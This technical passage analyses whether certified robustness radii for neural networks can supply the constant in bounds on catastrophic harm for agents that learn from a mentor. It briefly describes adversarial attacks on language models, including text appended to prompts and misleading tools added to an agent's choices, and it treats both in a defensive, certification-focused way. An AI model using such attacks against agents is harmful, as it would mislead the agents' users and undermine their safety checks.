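| 145 million parameters, trained on internet text | below 10 | 21% |
| Trained on internet text to match an ordinary baseline | 10<sup>264</sup> | 39.4% |

Of the two models trained on internet text, the one with a Lipschitz bound below 10 has little more than half the accuracy of the ordinary baseline. The other has a bound of 10<sup>264</sup>, so even a margin of a million would certify a radius below 10<sup>−258</sup>. Its true Lipschitz constant is probably far smaller, but the certified radius has to be calculated from the proven bound.

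### Distances between texts

An adversary can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can't change a word by a small amount in the same way, so certificates for text need another measure of change. The simplest measure is the number of words that differ. Edit distance also counts insertions and deletions. A third approach allows only replacements from a list of synonyms. Researchers can also measure straight-line distance between embeddings, but most points near an embedding do not correspond to any text, so a ball around one sentence's embedding may not contain the embedding of any other sentence.

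Smoothing by masking gives a radius in words. The certifier hides a random selection of words in each copy of a text and takes a majority vote over the copies. Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy keeps four of them, and one label receives at least 95% of the vote. If an adversary replaces some words, every copy that hides all the replaced words stays the same, so only the other copies can change their vote:

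| Words replaced | Copies that include a replaced word | Guaranteed share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 75% |
| 2 | 37% | 58% |
| 3 | 51% | 44% |

The certified radius is therefore two words. Hiding more words would enlarge the radius for the same vote but make the text harder to classify, just as a larger σ makes images harder to classify. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words and replaces them with others of similar meaning, so the copies remain plausible sentences.

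Lipschitz certificates can also use edit distance. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extended edit distance. A single forward pass then gives a certified radius measured in edits.

Some text certificates have very large radii because they assume an adversary can change only certain parts of the text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a method that deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a detector on what remains. If the adversary has only added text at the end, deleting the right tokens restores the original prompt. Certified accuracy therefore depends mainly on how well the detector handles original prompts, and the certificate can cover long additions, though not arbitrary rewording.

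The ℓ2 radii from the intrusion-detection work on a language model cannot be expressed as changes to words, because the model's inputs are short lists of numbers that describe network traffic.

A small change to a text can reverse the right response. "Do not delete the backups" and "Do delete the backups" differ by one word, so an agent with a certified radius of one edit at either instruction would respond to both in the same way and get one of them wrong. Synonym lists avoid such cases only if the people who compile them correctly judge which replacements preserve the right response.

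### Frontier models and deployed agents

As of early October 2026, no developer seems to have published a certified radius for a frontier language model or for a deployed agent built on one. The closest work on language-model agents certifies probabilities instead of distances. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) examines how an agent chooses among external tools when someone has added misleading ones. Its method, LLMCert-T, draws the added tools from a specified distribution, runs the agent, records whether each run meets a safety specification, and computes confidence bounds on the probability of success. For added tools that look credible but do nothing, the upper bound was 0.20. It stayed below 0.50 even when the researchers made sure that the agent's options always included a suitable tool.

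Like the faster smoothing methods that rely on calibration data, LLMCert-T gives a guarantee only on average over a distribution, here the chosen distribution of added tools.

Smoothing could in principle certify a frontier model's choice from a fixed list of actions, because it does not need access to the weights. At 10,000 samples per decision, each choice would take about 10,000 times as much compute, and the model would also have to perform well on masked or altered text. Free-form answers are harder to certify because each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. A single changed token can therefore alter the rest of the answer, much as a single changed action can alter the rest of an episode.

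## Certified radii put into the catastrophe bounds

Plaut and colleagues bound an agent's added harm by LεM, so certified radii would help with that guarantee if they yielded a small enough L. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The derivations and figures below are new and unreviewed unless credited to a source.

### From a radius to L

Suppose the mentor is a neural network, such as a large model that costs too much to run at every step. Let *r* be its stable radius at the current state *s*, and let *s′* be any other state.

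- If *s′* is closer than *r*, the mentor takes the same action in both states, so copying costs nothing.
- If *s′* is at least *r* away, copying costs at most 1, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With L = 1/*r*, local generalization permits a cost of at least 1 at that distance.

Local generalization therefore holds at *s* with L = 1/*r*, which is 7.1 for a radius of 36/255 and 1 for a radius of 1.0. A certified radius can replace the stable radius, though it may give a higher L than necessary. Hu and colleagues certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255. If their network were the mentor, local generalization would hold with L = 7.1 at each of those images.

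The theorems require a single L that holds for every pair of states, and 1/*r* cannot provide one because it grows without limit as a state approaches a decision boundary and its radius *r* shrinks to 0.

A certified radius *r* can identify states where copying the mentor adds no harm, but putting 1/*r* into the bound as L does not usefully limit the harm from copying elsewhere. The agent adds harm only when it follows a wrong proposal, and it follows one only if the mentor gave that answer in a stored state within the familiarity threshold ε. The mentor's action then differs between two states at most ε apart, so the stable radius at the current state is at most ε. If the radius is larger than ε, this kind of error cannot happen. If it is smaller, Lε = ε/*r* is above 1 and the bound allows catastrophe to be certain.

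### The decision boundary

All the harm that the theorems have to limit therefore occurs close to the mentor's decision boundaries. For example, a one-pixel traffic light in a camera picture might change gradually from red to green, with the mentor switching from braking to driving halfway. If driving is ten percentage points less safe than braking at the switching point, two pictures 0.001 apart on either side of it require an L of about 100, and two pictures 0.00001 apart require about 10,000. The required L grows without limit as the pictures get closer, so a finite L is possible only if braking and driving are equally safe where the mentor switches.

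For payoffs that vary smoothly, this condition is also sufficient. Let the payoff of each fixed action have Lipschitz constant G, and suppose that wherever the mentor switches, the old and new actions are equally safe. To compare *s* with *s′*, follow the straight line between them:

1. Track the payoff of whatever action the mentor takes at each point on the line. Between switches it changes by at most G per unit of distance, and at a switch it does not jump. Over the whole line it changes by at most G‖*s* − *s′*‖.
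2. Take the mentor's action at *s′* and evaluate it at *s* instead. This changes its payoff by at most another G‖*s* − *s′*‖.
3. In *s*, the copied action is therefore within 2G‖*s* − *s′*‖ of the mentor's own choice, so local generalization holds with L = 2G.

The argument assumes that the mentor switches finitely many times along the line. Plaut and colleagues obtain the same constant for an optimal mentor. An optimal mentor meets the boundary condition automatically, because it would have switched earlier if the new action had already been safer. A mentor that always overlooks a third, safer action can also meet the condition, as long as it chooses the better of the other two.

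Certificates contain no information about this condition, because the scores and votes that determine a radius do not depend on the labels' real-world effects. Swapping the labels "brake" and "drive" in a network's output would make the car drive at red lights but leave every certified radius unchanged.

The boundary condition fails most severely when the mentor's action has a payoff of 1 and every other action has a payoff of 0. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent facing these payoffs must avoid all errors, and they prove that doing so is impossible even for some easily learned policies. A mentor network could have a certified radius of 1.0 at every state the agent has stored, and the agent could still face these payoffs.

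### A mentor that acts on noisy inputs

Noise can remove the abrupt switch. Suppose the mentor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the state and acts on the result. Near a boundary it then takes each action some of the time, and the proportions change gradually. This gives a finite L for any payoffs at all:

1. The noisy copies of *s* and *s′* form two clouds of the same shape, and only their centres differ.
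2. Along the line joining the centres, the clouds are two bell curves that cross halfway. The share of one cloud that the other does not overlap is 2Φ(‖*s* − *s′*‖/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
3. The overlapping parts lead to the same actions in the same proportions, so they contribute equally to the expected payoff in *s*. The remaining share can change that payoff by at most 1 per unit of probability.
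4. The curve Φ is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/√(2π), which turns the share into a bound proportional to distance.

Writing π for the mentor's noise-free policy and *z* for the noise, the result is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\,\mu_t(s,\pi(s+z))-\mathbb{E}\,\mu_t(s,\pi(s'+z))\,\right| \;\le\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert}{2\sigma}\right)-1 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

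so L = 1/(σ√(2π)), or 0.80 for σ = 0.5. If two states are 0.1 apart, copying costs at most eight percentage points of safety on average. The same overlap argument limits how much the distribution of next states can change, which is the stronger condition that Plaut and colleagues need for their result on reward.

However, the noise makes the mentor less safe. Suppose a flat boundary separates states where an action is safe from states where it is fatal, and the mentor without noise always chooses correctly. With σ = 0.5, a mentor 0.5 from the boundary takes the fatal action 16% of the time. To reduce this risk to one in 100 million per step, it would have to stay at least 2.8 away. The two closest photographs of different classes in Risse and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sample are 3.61 apart, so any boundary between them passes within 1.81 of at least one. Added harm measures how much worse the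 agent is than this noisier mentor, so it can be small even when the agent's total risk is high.

The theorems, as stated, also do not cover such a mentor. They require a deterministic mentor whose policy belongs to the known class, so that a default algorithm can eventually predict it. If the noise makes the mentor depart from its usual action on 1% of steps, every default is wrong on at least 1% of steps, and M grows in proportion to T. When no policy in the class predicts the mentor perfectly, typical learning algorithms are guaranteed only to make at most about √T more errors than the best policy in the class. Plaut and colleagues found this guarantee too weak for their result on reward.

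The agent's memory is another problem. The inequality limits the average loss from copying a fresh draw of the mentor's action, but the agent looks for a stored answer that matches the default's proposal. If the mentor ever drew the fatal action for a nearby input, the agent keeps that answer in memory and treats the action as familiar from then on.

A mentor that takes the majority vote over many noisy copies avoids both problems because it is deterministic, apart from sampling error. Randomized smoothing makes the vote shares smooth, but the certified classifier's action still switches abruptly when the vote reaches 50%, so the boundary returns and no finite L follows.

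### Combining stability with local generalization

In a safety argument, a certificate for the agent's network covers a different part from local generalization for the mentor. Suppose the agent has asked the mentor for help in state *s′*, and its network gives the mentor's answer there with a certified radius of *r*.

| What is proven | What follows for a state within *r* of *s′* |
|---|---|
| The agent's certified radius only | The agent repeats the mentor's answer, but the answer may be dangerous in the new state |
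| Local generalization only | The mentor's answer is still nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice, but the agent may do something else |
| Both | The agent's payoff is at most L*r* below the mentor's |

Neither property implies the other. A network that always accelerates has an unlimited stable radius, whatever is in front of the car. If all actions are equally safe, local generalization holds for any L, even if the agent's choice changes whenever a pixel does.

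Together they turn one answer from the mentor into a guarantee for a whole ball of states. The guarantee weakens towards the edge of the ball, so the states added by a larger radius are only weakly protected. With L = 1 and *r* = 0.141, the agent can lose up to 14 percentage points of safety in a single step. To keep the added harm below 0.01 over 1,000 steps near the edge of such balls, L would have to be at most 0.00007.

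The agent in the theorems does not need a certificate for its own network, because the familiarity test already ensures that it repeats a nearby answer. A certificate would be more useful for an agent that cannot store earlier cases or search them while running.

### The L that radii give and the L that the bounds need

Only the product of L and the diameter of the input space is meaningful, so the table also gives L in units where the diameter is 1. This multiplies L by 55.4 for CIFAR-10 images and by 388 for 224×224 ImageNet images.

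| Source of the constant | L in pixel distance | L at diameter 1, CIFAR-10 | L at diameter 1, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of 36/255 | 7.1 | 393 | 2,748 |
| Radius of 1.0 | 1.0 | 55 | 388 |
| Noisy mentor, σ = 0.5 | 0.80 | 44 | 310 |

The rows for radii are generous to the certificates, because 1/*r* is valid only at states that have such a radius.

The next table shows how small L must be to keep the added harm at or below 0.01 over T = 10<sup>12</sup> steps, using the ε and the number of random queries that Plaut and colleagues choose. It assumes *d* = 1, the easiest nontrivial policy class to learn. The VC column sets the bound's unstated constants to 1 and leaves out *c*, the term for how concentrated the inputs are. The Littlestone column needs neither simplification, because the proof gives an explicit bound of L·*d*·T<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup> without a logarithm.

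| Dimensions *n* | Threshold ε | Steps with a random query | Largest L, VC | Largest L, Littlestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.36 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.036 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3.2% | 0.011 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 28% | 0.0013 | 0.035 |
| 3,072 | 0.99 | 99.6% | 0.00036 | 0.010 |

For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the constants from radii and noise are 4,400 to 39,000 times too large by the Littlestone column, and about 120,000 to 1.1 million times too large by the VC column.

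Larger radii would close only part of this gap. If the mentor's action is safe in one state but certain to cause a catastrophe when copied in another, L must be at least 1 when the diameter is 1, whatever the mentor's policy. An L of 1 is within the limits in the Littlestone column only for one or two dimensions, and never within those in the VC column. Certified radii on CIFAR-10 account for a factor of 55 to 393 above this minimum. The rest of the gap comes from the number of dimensions, the length of the run and the size of the harm target.

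### How loose the bounds may be

These values of L are sufficient for the guarantee, but an agent could be safe without meeting them. In the proof, every error counts as the full Lε, although the matching stored state may be much closer than ε and the copied action may be just as safe as the mentor's. An agent could therefore do far better than its bound.

The omitted term *c* has the opposite effect. If every state that occurs lies in a set with one millionth of the reference distribution's probability, *c* is at least a million, while *d* log T in the table is only about 28. If the reference distribution were uniformly random pixels, *c* would be enormous for photographs. Plaut and colleagues allow any reference distribution, but their algorithm for the VC case uses it to build a finite list of policies, so the designer has to choose a suitable distribution in advance.

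The query rates are also tight. The agent asks at random with the probability in the table, however simple its surroundings, so with 3,072 dimensions it would ask on 99.6% of steps. The algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe* balances queries against harm differently. For one-dimensional states, it asks at random on 1% of steps instead of 0.1%, and the exponent of T in its harm bound is 0.0001 instead of 0.001. With 3,072 dimensions, it would ask on 99.8% of steps.

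Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko's earlier bound, for problems where every error is recoverable, has the same dimension-dependent exponent. This suggests that the dependence on dimension comes from learning in a continuous space rather than from catastrophe, though it does not prove that a better algorithm is impossible. Bounds for finitely many states avoid the exponent but grow in proportion to the number of states, and there are about 10<sup>7,398</sup> possible CIFAR-10 images.

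A designer can also ignore the theorem's recommended settings. In the Littlestone case with *d* = 1, random queries on half of the steps limit M to 2 for any T. Keeping the added harm to at most 0.01 then requires ε ≤ 0.005/L, whatever the dimension. In pixel distance, this limit is 0.0063 for L = 0.80 and 0.0007 for L = 7.1. But camera noise alone can move a 32×32 picture by about 0.31 between frames, so almost every frame would be unfamiliar, and the harm guarantee would hold because the agent would query almost all the time.

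### Setting the threshold equal to the radius

If the mentor is a network with certificates, the agent can use each certified radius as its threshold. At every query, the mentor returns its action and its certified radius *r*, and the agent stores both. When a later state is within *r* of a previously queried state, the agent repeats the action stored for that state. Otherwise, it queries the mentor again.

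The agent then always takes the mentor's action, so its added harm is zero. This holds without L, a default algorithm or any assumption about the policy class. With certificates from randomized smoothing, the mentor is the majority vote, and the probability that the agent ever departs from it is at most the number of queries times α, the failure probability of one certificate. This bound does not depend on the number of steps, because a valid certificate covers its whole ball however often the agent returns to it.

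Certified balls are useful only if later states fall inside them. The largest LipNeXt certifies a radius of at least 0.42 for more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images, which would cover the camera noise of 0.31 in a motionless scene. At 224×224 pixels the noise is about 2.1, but the best smoothed ImageNet classifier certifies a radius of 2.0 for only 40% of images. New photographs would rarely fall inside any stored ball, because real images are seldom that close to each other.

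The savings also have to exceed the computation needed for certification. A Lipschitz-bounded mentor produces its radius along with its answer, with almost no extra computation. A smoothed mentor needs about 10,000 network evaluations per certificate, so if the alternative is to run the network once per step, each stored ball must replace more than 10,000 later evaluations before the method saves anything. Human mentors, whom Plaut and colleagues have in mind for surgery and driving, have no certified radius. Certifying a network trained to imitate a human would not prove that the human would make the same choice throughout the ball.

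### What an encoding would have to preserve

Since the theorems allow any numerical description of a situation, a designer could replace pixels with a much shorter list of features. Let ψ be the encoding that turns a state into features, and suppose two positive constants A and B satisfy

$$A\,\lVert s-s'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \psi(s)-\psi(s')\rVert \;\le\; B\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

for all pairs of states that can occur. Such an encoding is distance-aware, or two-sided Lipschitz. The lower bound prevents it from merging situations that differ, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the picture from producing a large change in the features.

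A certified radius can be converted between pixel distance and feature distance, with a different constant for each direction. If the mentor has a certified radius of *r* in pixel distance, any state whose features lie within A*r* is within *r* in pixels, so the certified radius in feature distance is A*r*. This requires a positive A, without which a certificate for pixels guarantees nothing about states with similar features. If the mentor acts on the features and has a certified radius of *r* there, the certified radius in pixels is *r*/B.

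Local generalization with constant L in pixel distance becomes local generalization with constant L/A in feature distance. The diameter grows by a factor of at most B, so the bound on the product of L and the diameter is multiplied by B/A, which is at least 1. An encoding that preserves pixel distances can therefore reduce the number of dimensions, but this argument doesn't show that it improves smoothness.

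A network that satisfies the lower bound with a positive A can reduce the dimension only if the states that occur already fill few dimensions. A cube in 3,072 dimensions contains on the order of (1/*x*)<sup>3,072</sup> points that are at least *x* apart. A positive A would keep their features at least A*x* apart, but a space with ten features has room for only on the order of (1/*x*)<sup>10</sup> such points. For small *x* they cannot all fit, so the features of some pairs must be less than A*x* apart. The lower bound therefore cannot hold for every possible image, though it can hold for the pictures a camera takes.

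Pixel distance is also a poor distance to preserve, since slightly brightening a picture can move it further than turning a one-pixel traffic light from red to green. The encoding has to keep two states apart if copying an action between them is dangerous, but it can merge states that differ only in brightness. Suppose it has three features scaled from 0 to 1, such as the colour of the light, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the car's speed. If copying an action between a red-light state and a green-light one can be fatal, L is at least 1. The diameter is √3, so the product of the two can be as low as 1.73. For a 32×32 picture with a one-pixel light, where red and green are 1.41 apart, the product is at least 39. The three-feature encoding's product is close to the minimum of 1, but the value required in the table for three dimensions is 0.32. Meeting the harm target would take a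 run of about 10<sup>18</sup> steps.

This encoding improves smoothness because it ignores most pixel changes, so its A is 0 and pixel certificates do not carry over to it. Someone would have to prove separately that the network reads the features correctly from the picture. A network that mistakes a red light for a green one gives the agent the wrong state, which makes every distance computed from that state wrong.

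The networks with the best deterministic certificates do not provide a two-sided encoding either. Hu and colleagues build LipNeXt from rotations and shifts that preserve distances, but two other components can map different inputs to the same output. The activation function takes the absolute value of some channels, so 3 and −3 become the same number. Near the end, a pooling step replaces each channel's values across the image with the square root of the sum of their squares. A channel with values 3 and 4 at two positions then gives 5, as does one with 5 and 0. Both steps keep the Lipschitz constant at 1, which is enough for a certificate, but a familiarity test on the pooled features could measure a distance of 0 between very different pictures.

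A network learns to merge states that need the same label in its training data. If a new kind of danger depends on a difference that never mattered during training, the features may omit that difference, and the agent would treat the dangerous state as familiar. If the measured distance can be too small by a factor of up to *q*, the agent may accept a stored state as far away as *q*ε, and the bound on added harm becomes *q*LεM. If the features merge dangerous states with safe ones, no finite *q* exists. If the measured distance is too large, the agent only makes more queries.

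### Intrinsic dimension in the covering argument

The agent might not need a new encoding if the states it visits vary in few independent ways. In Plaut and colleagues' proof, the dimension *n* appears only when they use the volume of an *n*-dimensional ball to count how many visited states with the same mentor action can lie more than ε apart. The harm bound LεM does not contain *n* directly. If the visited states have a lower intrinsic dimension *n*₀, meaning that at most a constant times (D/ε)<sup>*n*₀</sup> of them can lie more than ε apart, the count holds with *n*₀ in place of *n*.

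The agent can keep measuring distances between pixels, but the designer also has to use *n*₀ to choose ε and the number of random queries. With the original settings for *n* = 3,072, the agent would still ask at random on 99.6% of the steps. If the estimate of *n*₀ is too low, the harm bound still holds, but ε is smaller than necessary, so the agent may ask for help more often than the query bound predicts.

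Pope and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of 13 to 26. With these dimensions, random queries over 10<sup>12</sup> steps fall to between 37% and 60% of steps. The largest permitted L in the Littlestone case rises only to between 0.017 and 0.027, still far below the minimum of 1 for a task in which copying can be fatal. With L = 1 and 13 dimensions, reducing the added harm to 0.01 would take 10<sup>56</sup> steps.

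The harm bound stays weak because the thresholds are so large. For 13 dimensions, ε is 0.14 of the diameter, or 7.7 in pixel distance, which is more than twice the distance between the closest photographs of different classes in Risse and colleagues' sample. For 26 dimensions, ε is about 20 in pixel distance, and people in Borji's pilot study could no longer recognize most pictures altered by a distance of 16. The agent would therefore count a photograph of a different object as a familiar case if the mentor's answer for that photograph matched the proposed action.

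A threshold small enough for the harm target has the opposite problem, because at that scale the intrinsic dimension of camera images is the full 3,072. The estimates of 13 to 26 describe distances between separate photographs. The threshold here is 0.0063, while noise alone separates two frames of the same scene by 0.31, and this noise is independent in every colour value, so it varies in all 3,072 dimensions. Averaging frames would reduce the noise, but each average would need about 2,400 frames to bring two averages of a motionless scene within the threshold.
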